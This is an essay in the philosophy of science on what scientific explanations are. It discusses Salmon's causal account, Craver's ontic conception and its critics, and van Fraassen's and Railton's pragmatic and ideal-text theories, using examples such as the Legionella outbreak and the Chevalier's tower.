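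Salmon's causal-mechanical account starts from the difference between causal processes and pseudo-processes. Suppose a rotating spotlight in the middle of a circular room casts a moving spot of light on the wall. If someone puts a red filter in front of the lamp, the beam is red all the way to the wall. The beam is a causal process because it can transmit a mark, meaning a change made at one place that persists further on. If someone instead sticks red cellophane on the wall, the spot turns red only while it crosses the cellophane, so the spot is a pseudo-process.

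Salmon, an empiricist in the tradition of David Hume, did not want to credit the beam with a mysterious power to carry marks, so he adapted Bertrand Russell's account of motion. On Russell's account, an arrow moving from one place to another is nothing more than the arrow being at each point in between at the corresponding time. Likewise, a beam transmits a mark from one point to another if the mark is present at every point in between without anyone adding it again.

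A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other lastingly, as when two billiard balls collide. Two crossing beams of light do not interact in this sense, because each continues unchanged afterwards. To explain an event is to describe the processes and interactions that led to it. The barometer does not explain the storm, because no process leads from it to the storm. The flagpole explains its shadow because it interacts with light that would otherwise have reached the ground.

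Salmon thought this account also made clear what explanations add to descriptions. If an explanation only shows that an event was to be expected, it is hard to see what it gives to people who can already predict the event. On his account, an explanation gives them knowledge of mechanisms, which are often hidden. In 1976, for example, many people who attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia fell ill at about the same time. Nobody could explain this satisfactorily until scientists identified the *Legionella* bacillus and found its source.

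### Problems for the causal account

Nancy Cartwright found a flaw in the mark test. Suppose someone puts a red lens on the rotating lamp a few nanoseconds before the spot reaches the red cellophane. The spot turns red at the cellophane and stays red, so it seems to transmit a mark. Salmon therefore added a condition about what would have happened without the interaction. The cellophane does not count as marking the spot, because the spot would have been red from that point on anyway.

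Salmon regretted relying on counterfactual claims, because he had no analysis of them, only the proposal that controlled experiments could test them. He noted that the rival views had a similar problem, since the modal conception relies on necessity and Hempel's relies on laws, and philosophers struggle to analyse necessity, laws or counterfactuals without using one of the others.

In the 1990s Salmon adopted a modified version of Phil Dowe's proposal to replace marks with conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge. On this account, a process is causal if it transmits a fixed amount of such a quantity without any interaction that exchanges it. The definition no longer relies on counterfactuals, because it depends on what the process actually carries.

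Quantum mechanics is a more serious problem. Salmon's processes are continuous and his interactions happen in one place, but measurements on particles that are far apart can give correlated results. Physicists have ruled out local hidden causes as an explanation. In his 1984 book, Salmon concluded that quantum mechanics does not explain the correlations. By 1990 his answer was "In a sense 'yes', but in another sense 'no'." The theory explains them by bringing them under a few very general principles, but it doesn't provide a causal mechanism. Woodward suggests that the demand for such a mechanism may be misguided.

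Radioactive decay raises the same difficulty. As Woodward points out, physicists calculate the chance that a particle will tunnel through a barrier without tracing a continuous process leading to its escape. So the example that most undermines Hempel's theory doesn't fit Salmon's causal account either. Railton's model handles it better because it doesn't require all explanations to be causal.

Railton also gave the Pauli exclusion principle as an example of a law that explains without describing causes. The principle states that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same quantum state, which is why they do not all occupy the lowest energy level. In 1984 Salmon had said that structural laws of this kind explain only if they have causal explanations. But he had been thinking of the ideal gas law, which physicists can explain by the motion of molecules. He later accepted that the Pauli principle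 is not causal, and said that he would have given such explanations much more attention if he had read Railton's dissertation sooner.

These cases make the ontic conception harder to defend, though they do not refute it, because it allows the patterns in the world to be lawful without being causal. Salmon used causation to exclude the barometer and the shadow as explanations. If some laws explain without causation, he needs another way to tell which laws explain and which only support predictions.

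Even where the causal account applies, it may not identify which features of a process explain the outcome. In Christopher Hitchcock's example, reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cue with blue chalk on its tip strikes a billiard ball. The cue gives the ball momentum and a blue spot, and the ball carries both across the table. The momentum, not the spot, explains where the ball goes, but we cannot learn this by tracing the process. Hitchcock, like Woodward, thought that an explanation should show what the outcome depends on, so that people can tell what would have happened if things had been different.

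Salmon had earlier decided that statistical relations do not explain anything and are only evidence for causes. In 1997 he conceded that neither causal processes nor statistical relevance can explain anything without the other. He compared the causal processes to a telephone network, which shows who is connected but not what messages they send. He also brought counterfactuals back into his theory. Saying that a baseball broke a window normally implies that the window would not have broken if the ball had not hit it, and Salmon thought that well-established statistics could support such claims.

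Gases raise a similar problem. Nobody can trace the path of every molecule, and saying that the gas consists of colliding molecules explains very little. Physicists make general assumptions about the speeds and collisions of the molecules and derive the behaviour of the gas as a whole. Woodward argues that they leave out causal details partly so that they can solve the equations and cover many cases, and that such epistemic concerns help determine what makes a good explanation. One can accept this and still agree with Salmon that explanations have to describe the world correctly.

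By 1990 Salmon accepted that science has at least two legitimate kinds of explanation, one that reveals mechanisms and one that unifies phenomena under general principles. His example was a boy holding a helium balloon on a plane. When the plane accelerates for take-off, the balloon moves forward. One explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air and makes it denser at the back, so the balloon, which is lighter than the air it displaces, moves towards the thinner air at the front. Another uses Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to a gravitational field, so the balloon moves forward in the accelerating plane for the same reason that it rises on the ground. Salmon thought that neither explanation was better in itself, but that the one about air pressure was better for the boy, who could not have followed the other.

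## Are explanations things in the world or representations of it?

In 1976, the *Legionella* bacillus made people at an American Legion convention ill, but months passed before anyone identified it. Philosophers disagree about whether the bacillus already explained the illness during those months, or whether the illness had no explanation until someone described what the bacillus had done.

Salmon wrote in 1989, in a passage quoted in Hochstein's *Dimensions of explanation* (2023), that supporters of the ontic conception can apply the word "explanation" either to the facts that produced an event or to statements reporting those facts. Some later supporters applied it only to the facts. Salmon attributed this stronger view to Coffa, but Wright and van Eck point out in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018) that Coffa wrote very little about it and that most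 of the evidence is Salmon's testimony. They find an earlier hint of the view in a retelling of one of Hempel's examples. In 1942 Hempel explained why a car radiator burst on a cold night, using statements about the conditions that led to it. When the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright repeated the example in 1971, he left out the statements, so the frost and the full tank themselves seemed to be the explanation.

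Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, has developed the strong view furthest. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007) he wrote that ontic explanations are "full-bodied things" and not representations. A mechanism, unlike a description of it, cannot be accurate or inaccurate.

### Craver's four uses of "explain"

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguishes four uses of the word. The examples all concern the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell:

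- **Communicative:** Jon, a lecturer, explains the action potential to a class.
- **Ontic:** The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains the action potential.
- **Textual:** The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952, explains the action potential.
- **Cognitive:** Jon's mental representation of the mechanism explains the action potential. (English speakers would normally say that Jon understands it.)

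One sign that the uses of "explain" differ is that they don't combine. "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" sounds wrong because Jon explains it by describing it in a lecture, while the ions explain it by producing it. Only the ions' use, the ontic one, would still make sense in a world without anyone to represent anything.

One of Craver's two main reasons for treating the ontic use as basic is that people naturally say that undiscovered phenomena have explanations, and that some phenomena have explanations too complex for anyone ever to understand. On this view, the bacillus explained the illness before anyone knew the bacillus existed, and the scientists who identified it discovered an existing explanation.

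A footnote in Craver's paper weakens this argument. The philosopher Ken Aizawa had suggested that Hempel's theory can accommodate such remarks if explanation depends on what one could rationally expect, whether or not anyone does expect it. A sound deduction of the illness from laws and facts about the bacillus would then explain the illness even if nobody had worked out the deduction. So one can believe in undiscovered explanations without believing that the bacillus itself is one. But this helps only with deductive explanations. Not everyone who inhales the bacillus falls ill, so Hempel would probably have needed a statistical argument, and he made those relative to what scientists accept at the time.

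Craver's other argument, about standards, seems to me much stronger. Suppose Jon teaches a class that tiny black holes inside the cell produce action potentials. The students may follow every word and feel that they understand, but Jon has not explained action potentials, because there are no black holes in the cell.

Truth is also not enough to make a representation explanatory. Snell's law correctly describes how light bends when it passes from air into water, but does not explain why light bends. A true sketch of memory as encoding, storage and retrieval explains little until someone fills in how the brain does these things. Other true models fail to explain because they only allow predictions, as in the barometer example, or because they include something irrelevant, as in the birth control example.

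Craver thinks better formatting could not fix any of these models, because the problem is what they represent. The same objection applies to psychological theories of explanation. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that people understand something when their brains activate a prototype, a stored pattern that fits the case. Craver replies that someone can recognize a man called Ike in a crowd this way without understanding why Ike is a bookie.

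This is a good reason to think that a representation explains something because of what it represents. But it does not follow that the thing represented is itself an explanation, just as the layout of the streets in Paris can make a map accurate without the streets being a map.

### Wright and van Eck's three arguments

Wright and van Eck defend a version of the epistemic conception in which explanations are complexes of representations meant to increase knowledge of the world. They accept that "explain" has several meanings but deny that this shows one of them is the ontic sense.

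Arthur Collins argued in 1966 that a cause explains nothing until someone cites it, just as a key opens nothing until someone uses it. People still say that the moon explains the tides, as they say that a key opens a door. Wright and van Eck add the example of a vet who says that grapes explain a dog's kidney failure. The vet means that the grapes caused it and that citing them answers the owner's question, not that the grapes themselves do any explaining.

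They also use a test from David-Hillel Ruben. Suppose that a hurricane explains some deaths, and that the hurricane is the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday. It sounds false to say that the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the deaths. If explaining were a relation between events, their descriptions should not matter. I don't find this decisive, since a supporter of the ontic view could say that the odd sentence is true but unhelpful. But it does show that ordinary uses of "explains" are weak evidence for the ontic view. *What can polysemy tell us about theories of explanation?* treats these uses as transfers of meaning, as when a waiter says that the ham sandwich left without paying.

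Even if "explanation" has an ontic sense, Craver's conclusion also requires that all its other senses refer to mere "texts", which describe explanations but never are explanations. Wright and van Eck can find no reason to accept this without already assuming the ontic view. They would presumably treat "the illness had an unknown explanation" as shorthand for saying that it had an unknown cause, which someone might one day cite.

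Their second argument is a dilemma about generality. Defenders of ontic explanation usually illustrate it with particular causes, such as a severed brake cable or the blowout preventer that failed before the 2010 BP oil spill. But scientists mostly want to explain kinds of things. Cardiologists want to explain heart disease, not only what went wrong in Smith's chest. Salmon himself wrote in 1975 that explanations of particular events seldom have scientific importance, as opposed to practical value. But kinds and generalizations cannot cause anything. As Wright and van Eck put it, the class of hammering events "pounds no nails". So if explanations are particular causes, they are rarely of scientific interest, and if they are general, they are not ontic.

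The bacilli in the legionnaires' lungs might be the ontic explanation of the Philadelphia outbreak, but they would not explain why *Legionella* causes pneumonia in general, which is what doctors need to know for the next outbreak.

This argument works against anyone who thinks that only particular causes explain. Craver's official position is broader. It allows laws, symmetries and statistical relations to count as ontic structures, so a law such as the Pauli exclusion principle could itself be the explanation of a regularity. Wright and van Eck admit in a note that their opponents could appeal to general causation or to causal facts, and that the argument might then need restricting. But they think supporters would then have to give up much of what they inherited from Salmon, and would need an account of what facts are, including facts about things that did not happen, such as the preventer's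 failure to engage. Karadimas, in *Explanation, representation and information*, goes further and disputes the assumption that the ontic view can at least claim causal explanations of particular events.

The third argument concerns the more moderate view that explanations are representations, but good ones must meet "ontic constraints", that is, they must correctly describe what is in the world. Wright and van Eck reply that this gives up the ontic conception, because only representations can be correct or incorrect. Any epistemic view that requires explanations to be true already includes the same constraint.

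They are right, but their point settles less than they suggest. Craver also holds that representations convey explanatory information only when they describe ontic explanations, which gives the world priority over people's needs. Van Eck had argued in 2015 that epistemic constraints come first, because scientists must discover a mechanism before they can describe it. Van Eck seems to confuse the order in which scientists work with what makes the result correct. Scientists had to search for the bacillus, but their report was correct because the bacillus was there and had made people ill.

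Wright and van Eck, who defend the epistemic conception, also acknowledge that its supporters often call explanations descriptions, or answers to why-questions or how-questions, without saying what makes a description an explanation or which of these questions ask for one. They add that some supporters fail to distinguish representations from how people use them, and that others confuse explanation with understanding.

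The missing account of what makes a description an explanation is a serious gap. A report that the barometer is falling is a representation, and it increases people's knowledge of the weather, but it doesn't explain the storm. The obvious way to exclude it is to require that an explanation represent causes or something similar in the world, which is what Craver wanted. Wright and van Eck also say that the relation between their conception and understanding is unclear. So even if all three arguments succeed, they don't show that an explanation has to improve anybody's understanding.

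### What explanations are and how they work

The philosopher Alisa Bokulich distinguishes a *conception* of explanation, which is a view of what explanations are, from an *account*, which is a view of how they work. One can therefore hold that explanations are representations and also that many of them work by representing causes.

Salmon's best arguments against Hempel, the barometer and flagpole examples, suggest that explanations have to cite causes. They do not bear on whether the flagpole itself is an explanation, so someone who accepts everything Salmon said about them can still reject the ontic conception in Craver's sense.

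In *Representing and Explaining*, Bokulich calls the ontic conception "fundamentally misguided" and proposes an "eikonic" conception (from the Greek for "image"), on which explanations are products of an activity that uses representations. In the first instance, researchers explain the phenomenon as they conceptualize it within a particular project. In Philadelphia, for example, they might have set out to explain a pattern of infections or a pattern of poisonings, and they would have looked for different things in each case. On this conception, the bacillus explained nothing before anyone identified it, although the eventual explanation was causal.

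Bokulich is partly trying to make room for fictions in science. Physicists model the boiling of water as if the pot contained infinitely many molecules, and neuroscientists treat nerve fibres as perfect cylinders. Bokulich thinks such models can explain, and blames the ontic conception for much of the resistance to this idea. Craver answers that idealized models convey true information about the explanation without being true representations of it. A false assumption about the shape of a nerve fibre can make it easier to see how the ions produce the pulse. The two sides can agree about what such a model does for neuroscientists, and much of their remaining disagreement is about whether to call it an explanation.

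De Regt complains that Salmon's labels mislead because even causal explanations are items of knowledge. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had made a similar point in 1994. In a passage that Wright and van Eck quote, he wrote that everyone should grant that explanation is epistemic ("what else could it be?").

The complaint about the word is fair, but Salmon and Hempel still disagreed over whether an explanation has to give people grounds for expecting an event, and calling both of their theories epistemic does not settle who was right. De Regt's wording also implies something that some people will find hard to accept. If an explanation is an item of knowledge, then the legionnaires' illness had no explanation in the summer of 1976, no matter how many scientists were looking for one.

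### Attempts at reconciliation

Phyllis Illari proposed in 2013 that philosophers stop asking what explanations are and ask what makes them good. In her view, good explanations have to meet both ontic and epistemic constraints. The ontic constraint is that they describe what is really there, which investigators would have failed to do if they had named the wrong bacterium. The epistemic constraint is that people can understand and use them, so a correct report that no doctor could follow would also have failed. Her proposal sets aside whether the bacillus explained the illness before anyone found it. Oleksowicz likewise holds that science needs both ontic and epistemic norms.

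Illari also argues that the two kinds of constraint affect each other. In a passage that Hochstein quotes, she notes that quantum indeterminism and Newton's idea of forces acting at a distance once seemed impossible. People's sense of what is intelligible changes as they learn about the world.

The two kinds of standard can still conflict. Benjamin Sheredos argued in 2016 that the demand for general explanations undermines the priority of ontic constraints. A general explanation of how nerve cells fire has to leave out details that differ from cell to cell, so it cannot be as accurate as possible about each one. Sheredos concluded that scientists meet the two kinds of standard at different stages of their work. This seems more realistic than expecting a single explanation to satisfy every standard at once.

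Hochstein reduces Craver's four uses to three by combining the communicative and the cognitive. He argues that the communicative, the representational and the ontic are dimensions of every scientific explanation, not separate concepts. Pointing at a pot of boiling water does not explain why water turns to steam, even though everything responsible for the change is in the pot. A model that no scientist can understand does not explain anything to science either, although it need not be intelligible to five-year-olds.

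The hard case for this proposal is a model that leaves out the causes. The Navier–Stokes equations predict how fluids flow by treating them as continuous rather than as made of molecules. Hochstein replies that scientists still need to know about the molecules to use the equations properly. For example, the standard equations fail for liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped, so physicists have to use modified equations. He concludes that what scientists believe about the molecules is part of the explanation. But beliefs about molecules are themselves representations, so Wright and van Eck could accept this example without changing their position.

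Hochstein admits that the norms of his three dimensions can conflict, since extra detail can make an explanation more accurate but harder to follow. Hodgkin and Huxley described their own model inconsistently in the same paper, calling it both a sufficient explanation of many phenomena and merely an "empirical description". Hochstein compares judging an explanation to checking a used car, where buyers inspect the parts they have reason to worry about and assume the rest works. This is sensible advice, but it gives no way to decide which norm should take priority when two conflict. On his account, the bacillus supplied only the ontic dimension of an explanation that scientists had not yet completed.

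Another way to reconcile the two sides is to say that they were answering different questions. In a master's thesis, *The Epistemic and Ontic Conceptions of Scientific Explanation*, Taylor (2017) argues that Hempel was asking about explanation as a goal of science, while Railton was asking what it is for one thing to explain another. If so, we should not reject an answer to one question because it fails to answer the other. In the Philadelphia case, we could then say both that the bacillus explained the illness all along and that science had no explanation until someone found it.

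The distinction is useful, but it does not fit Hempel and Railton very well. Taylor quotes Railton's remark that explanation is "an activity not wholly practical in purpose", which he connects with the goal of understanding the world. That sounds like a view about what science is for. Hempel and Railton also disagreed about whether anything explains an improbable event.

Salmon rejected the principle, familiar from Mellor, that the same circumstances cannot explain two incompatible outcomes. Taylor applies the distinction to this principle and thinks Salmon was right to reject it for the ontic question, but that it may still hold for the epistemic one. In an example from Christopher Hitchcock, a student sees a photon pass through a polarizing filter and asks why the filter transmitted it rather than absorbing it. If she already knows every factor that affects the probability, nobody can tell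 her anything more. But if she does not yet know how the filter was oriented relative to the light, learning this could help answer her question, depending on what she takes for granted when she asks.

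## Explanations as answers to a person's question

Some philosophers think all explanation works as it does for Hitchcock's student with the filter. On their view, an explanation is an answer to a question, and nobody can judge the answer without knowing the question. Salmon treated this view as a version of the epistemic conception and called it erotetic, after the traditional name for the logic of questions. Most other writers call it the pragmatic account.

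In 1953 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite described an explanation as "an answer to a 'Why?' question which gives some intellectual satisfaction", but he did not develop the idea. Hempel and Oppenheim had also started from why-questions, but Sintonen points out in *Explanation* that questions played no further part in their analysis.

Sylvain Bromberger was the first to develop the idea at length, in the 1960s, starting from two kinds of ignorance. Suppose a woman has noticed that kettles hum shortly before they boil. She is sure there is a reason, but she sees a decisive objection to every reason she can think of. Bromberger called this a p-predicament. If the right answer is one she could not think of, perhaps because she lacks a concept it requires, she is in a b-predicament. Either way, the right answer is not among those she thinks possible, whereas it would be if she were wondering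 whether the kettle was on. An explanation gets her out of the predicament, but the same words would not help a physicist who already knew the answer. The answer must also be correct, so ending her puzzlement is not enough.

Bromberger denied that every request for an explanation is a why-question. People also ask how something could possibly have happened. For example, they might ask how a cat dropped upside down with no spin could land on its feet, which seems to violate the conservation of angular momentum. Hempel thought one could rephrase such questions as "Why did this happen, which I had thought impossible?" Salmon agreed in 1984 but later changed his mind, partly because of a plane that flipped onto its back as it crashed on take-off in a Denver snowstorm. Turbulence from another plane or ice on one wing could have flipped it. Either possibility answered the question of how the plane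 could have flipped, even though no one yet knew why it did.

### The parts of a why-question

The best-known pragmatic account is the one that van Fraassen (1980) gave in *The Scientific Image*. Unlike Bromberger, he held that every explanation answers a why-question. He thought philosophers had gone wrong by treating explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, when it also involves a context. The same sentence can express different questions in different contexts, and he identified each question with three things:

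$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact that the person wants explained. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the person is asking for.

His example of how the contrast class matters is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" A speaker can use the sentence to ask at least three questions, depending on which word is stressed:

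- **Why did *Adam* eat the apple?** The alternatives are that Eve, the serpent or the goat ate it.
- **Why did Adam *eat* the apple?** The alternatives are that he threw it away, gave it back to Eve or fed it to the goat.
- **Why did Adam eat the *apple*?** The alternatives are that he ate a pear or a pomegranate.

"Because he was hungry" is a good answer to "Why did he eat the apple?" when the stress is on "eat", but not when it is on "apple", since a pear would have fed him just as well.

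Contrast classes also help with Scriven's example of paresis, which only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not. If he is the only one who had syphilis, his syphilis answers her question. But it doesn't explain why he has paresis when the other members of his country club do not, if they all have a history of untreated syphilis too. Scriven and Hempel could therefore both be right, because they had different comparisons in mind.

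It is less clear that this requires a new theory of questions. *Discussion: The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (online 2022) argues that the contrast theory and the older view, that a why-question is about one proposition, can and should give equivalent readings. For instance, a defender of the older view could say that the mother wants an explanation of a longer proposition, namely that her eldest son has paresis and his brothers do not.

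Two questions can have the same topic and contrast class but require different sorts of reason. In an example van Fraassen adapted from Aristotle, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This sounds impudent, because the father presumably wanted to hear something like "We are expecting company." But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears he has caused a short circuit, the son's reply is just what he needs to know.

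### When to answer and how well

A direct answer to a why-question has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$." For this to be correct, four conditions must hold:

1. The topic $P_k$ is true.
2. Every other member of the contrast class is false.
3. $A$ is true.
4. $A$ bears the relation $R$ to the topic and the contrast class.

Van Fraassen meant only the fourth condition by "because". If he got up at seven because the milkman's clatter woke him, the clatter is a reason for someone asking what led up to his getting out of bed, but not for someone asking about his motives.

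Sometimes the right response is to reject the question. The question arises only if the theories and facts that people accept in the context imply that the topic is true and its alternatives are false, and do not rule out a relevant, true answer. Salmon's example is "Why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?" Hoffa, an American union leader, disappeared in 1975, and someone who knows only this should point out that nobody has established that he was murdered.

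Radioactive decay gives a different reason for rejecting a question. According to van Fraassen, physics can explain why a uranium atom decayed, since its structure makes it liable to decay. But physics also implies that nothing determines exactly when it will decay, so we should reject the question of why it decayed at that moment. Salmon found no fault with this treatment of rejected questions, although he insisted that physics explains improbable decays. His two positions are compatible if he meant that physics explains why the atom decayed, not why it decayed when it did.

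If the question does arise, van Fraassen proposed three tests of an answer:

- **Probability:** how likely $A$ is to be true, given what people accept.
- **Favouring:** how far $A$ favours the topic over the other members of the contrast class, given accepted theories and some of the known facts, but not the fact that the topic is true.
- **Comparison:** whether some other answer is more probable, favours the topic more, or makes $A$ irrelevant.

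$A$ can favour the topic even if it makes the topic less probable. Suppose there are 1,000 alternatives. At first, ten of them, including the topic, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. Given $A$, the topic has a probability of 0.09, and the other 999 alternatives share the remaining 0.91 equally, so each has about 0.0009. The topic is slightly less probable than before, but it is now almost 100 times as probable as any other alternative.

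Van Fraassen thus agreed with Salmon that a fact can help explain an event while lowering its probability, but he required more of an explanation than the statistical-relevance model did. In an example from Nancy Cartwright, someone sprays poison ivy with a defoliant that kills 90% of plants. The spraying is statistically relevant to a plant's survival, but "because someone sprayed it" is a bad answer to the question of why a surviving plant is alive. The answer fails the test of favouring, and it would fail Mellor's test too, since the spraying would have explained the plant's death at least as well.

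The comparison test covers cases like that of Janet, who applied to a university's history department and was rejected. The department she chose is a better answer to why she was rejected than the fact that she is a woman. The university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men because women tend to apply to the departments that reject more people. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, so once we know that Janet applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances.

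Van Fraassen had less confidence in these tests than in the rest of his theory, and he gave no formula for combining them. He thought this mattered little for the traditional problems of explanation, which he believed he had already solved by analysing the questions.

### The tower and the shadow

One of those problems was the asymmetry between a flagpole and its shadow. Van Fraassen thought it came from the sort of reason people usually want. If so, in some contexts the length of a shadow should explain the height of whatever casts it, and he wrote a short story describing one such context.

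The narrator is having tea on a terrace in France with the Chevalier, an old friend of his father's. A tower's shadow creeps towards them, and the narrator complains about the shadow's length. The Chevalier replies that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette, and that he made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. On his account, the tower's height explains the length of its shadow, as with the flagpole.

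That night a housemaid gives the narrator a different account. The tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, and "that is why the tower had to be so high".

The maid's answer seems to explain the tower by its shadow. Salmon objected that the real explanation is the Chevalier's earlier desire for a shadow of that length. He would not accept that effects can explain their causes, even when people act on purpose.

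Salmon's reply looks right. If someone had built a roof over the terrace just before the workmen finished, the tower's shadow would never have fallen on it, yet the maid's explanation of the height would have been just as good. Van Fraassen nearly concedes the point himself when he describes the story as a shift from one sort of efficient cause to another, "the second being a person's desires". A desire that existed before the tower is an ordinary cause of it. The story shows that context can change which cause people want to hear about, but not that it can turn an effect into an explanation of its cause.

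### Kennedy's horoscope

In their 1987 paper *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher and Salmon raised a more general objection, pointing out that the formal theory puts no restriction on $R$. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs, so one can take any truth and define a relation that links it to the topic and contrast class and links nothing else. The fact that grass is green could then answer the question of why President John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963.

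Their main example is less artificial. The topic is that Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, and the contrast class contains every other date in 1963 and the possibility that he survived the year. The relevance relation is astral influence. The answer accurately describes the positions of the sun, moon, planets and stars when he was born, and an astrologer's theory implies that he was sure to die on 22 November.

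Kitcher and Salmon argue that this answer does as well as possible on all three tests. The description is true, so no answer could be more probable. According to the astrologer's theory, it makes the actual date certain. No other answer can favour the date more strongly or make the horoscope irrelevant, because in astrology the sky at a person's birth is the main influence on their fate.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this objection rests on a misreading of van Fraassen, and credit the point to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context then selects from the factors that are relevant according to accepted science. Astral influence is not part of accepted science, so people should reject the question about Kennedy, and it makes no sense to ask how well the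 horoscope answers it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the role of context.

Salmon quoted the sentence but complained that nothing in the formal theory corresponds to it. Another passage in van Fraassen's book supports Salmon. When van Fraassen lists what might count as relevant to why an electrical conductor warped, he includes "even spells cast by witches", because the evaluation of answers comes later.

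But the evaluation excludes more than Kitcher and Salmon acknowledge. The test of favouring depends on the theories that people accept in the context. Nobody who accepts modern astronomy and medicine will find that the position of Saturn in 1917 made one date of death more likely than another, so the horoscope gets the highest rating only among people who believe in astrology.

For Salmon, this is a sufficient objection, because the believers are wrong about what explains Kennedy's death. Van Fraassen might accept that the horoscope explains the death relative to astrology. He thought that Newton's theory explains the tides even though it is false, and he treated "explains" as a relation between facts relative to a theory. He could still criticize astrology for its poor predictions, but his theory provides no further sense in which astrology's explanations are mistaken.

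Kitcher and Salmon present van Fraassen with a dilemma. If he leaves the relevance relation $R$ unrestricted, anything can explain anything. If he requires $R$ to be a genuine relevance relation, he has to say which relations are genuine, and he faces the old problems about laws and causes again. He would also have to accept that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observable facts. That would be hard for him to accept, because his constructive empiricism holds that science aims only at theories that are right about what people can observe.

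Lloyd and Anderson think van Fraassen can avoid the dilemma by using accepted theories to determine what is relevant. This works for astrology but less well for asymmetries. In one of his own examples, every chemical element has a characteristic atomic structure and emits a characteristic spectrum of light. Given atomic physics, each of these facts implies the other, but only the structure explains the spectrum. If a theory consists only of such implications, it doesn't determine which fact explains which. Something else must, and the story of the tower gives little reason to think the interests of the person asking do.

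### Correct explanations and good ones

Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) starts from the act of explaining. Suppose John feels ill this morning and a doctor says, "He drank too much last night." John's wife might say the same words to criticize him. For Achinstein, only the doctor has given an explanation, because only the doctor spoke in order to make John's condition understandable. He therefore defined an explanation as a pair consisting of a proposition and the act of explaining.

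The most useful part of his theory for the epistemic conception is a distinction between correct explanations and good ones. An explanation is correct if the proposition in it is true. It can be correct and still be a bad explanation for a particular audience, who may not be able to follow it or may have no interest in what it tells them. Achinstein thought that someone explaining a thing follows instructions, such as "give a cause" or "describe what the atoms are doing". Instructions are appropriate for an audience if four conditions hold, or if the explainer can reasonably believe that they do:

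1. The audience does not already understand the thing in the way the instructions require.
2. There is an answer that would enable them to understand it in that way.
3. They are interested in understanding it in that way.
4. Understanding it in that way would be valuable for them.

A doctor who wants John to stop drinking and a biochemist who studies hangovers need different instructions. Achinstein argued from the history of science that no single set of instructions suits every scientific audience.

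Salmon admired the distinction but thought Achinstein's account of correctness begged the question. According to Achinstein, a person understands why Nero fiddled if she knows that "The reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" is a correct answer. Salmon wanted to know what connects Nero's happiness with his fiddling and makes the answer correct. The assassination of Caesar is also a fact, but it is not the reason Nero fiddled. Hempel at least tried to describe the connection, by requiring a law and a valid argument. Achinstein replied to this objection but did not convince Salmon.

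### The ideal explanatory text

Salmon thought a 1981 paper by Railton supplied what both theories lacked. Railton imagined an ideal explanatory text for any event, which sets out every causal and lawful connection relevant to the event, at every level of detail, and derives all the laws involved from theory. The text for the Chevalier's tower would cover his desires, the builders' work, the strength of the stone and the forces between its atoms, and would trace the causes of each back through time.

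Nobody could write such a text, and Railton did not think scientists should try. They want to be able to produce any part of it when they need to. A chemist may not care where the elements in her reagents came from, but a cosmologist will, and a geologist may want to know how those elements came to be distributed over the earth's surface.

In practice, people give one another explanatory information. A statement provides this information to the extent that it would help someone who had never seen the ideal text answer questions about its contents. "She smoked for twenty years" can help to explain a case of lung cancer without mentioning any law, because it reduces uncertainty about the causes that the text would describe. Statements can therefore be more or less explanatory, although Railton admitted that there was no satisfactory theory of this kind of information.

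Salmon used the idea to divide the work between the ontic conception and the pragmatic account. The ideal text determines what is relevant, which is an objective matter. Context determines what is salient, or important to the people involved. To choose which part of the text to tell someone, one has to consider:

- what question she is asking, including its contrast class;
- what she already knows, and so which gaps need filling;
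- how much scientific detail she can take in.

The ideal text for Kennedy's death contains nothing about the sky at his birth, so the horoscope is misinformation no matter who is asking or what they believe.

The division also fits an example that van Fraassen took from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a doctor gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen thought that in one sense nobody can combine these answers, because the planner treats the brakes as fixed and imagines different shrubbery, while the carriage-builder does the opposite. But it can be true that better brakes would have prevented the accident despite the shrubbery and that lower shrubbery would have prevented it despite the brakes. An ideal text could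 support both claims, and the doctor and barrister would draw on other parts of it.

Van Fraassen rejected the idea of a complete explanation. He argued that an omniscient being with no particular interests would never ask why anything happened, so it would have all the information but no explanations. This is an objection to calling the text an explanation, but not to using it to determine which answers are correct, which is what Salmon needed it for.

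### What difference an unwritten text makes

Lloyd and Anderson object that nobody can look anything up in the ideal text. They imagine three people studying a group in which only one member has developed lung cancer. Bill asks whether her smoking history explains the cancer. Jane accepts a medical theory on which smoking matters, so she answers that the patient smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick says that smoking is irrelevant. He may reject Bill's question if he has a serious scientific theory on which smoking makes no difference, but he has no grounds for rejecting it if he is relying on a tarot reader.

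In each case, people can only consult the theories they accept. Lloyd and Anderson conclude that Salmon's combined account gives the same guidance as van Fraassen's about which questions to reject, what answers to give and how to judge them. Railton conceded part of this when he wrote that people will often be unable to say how much explanatory information an answer carries, because they do not fully know what the ideal text looks like.

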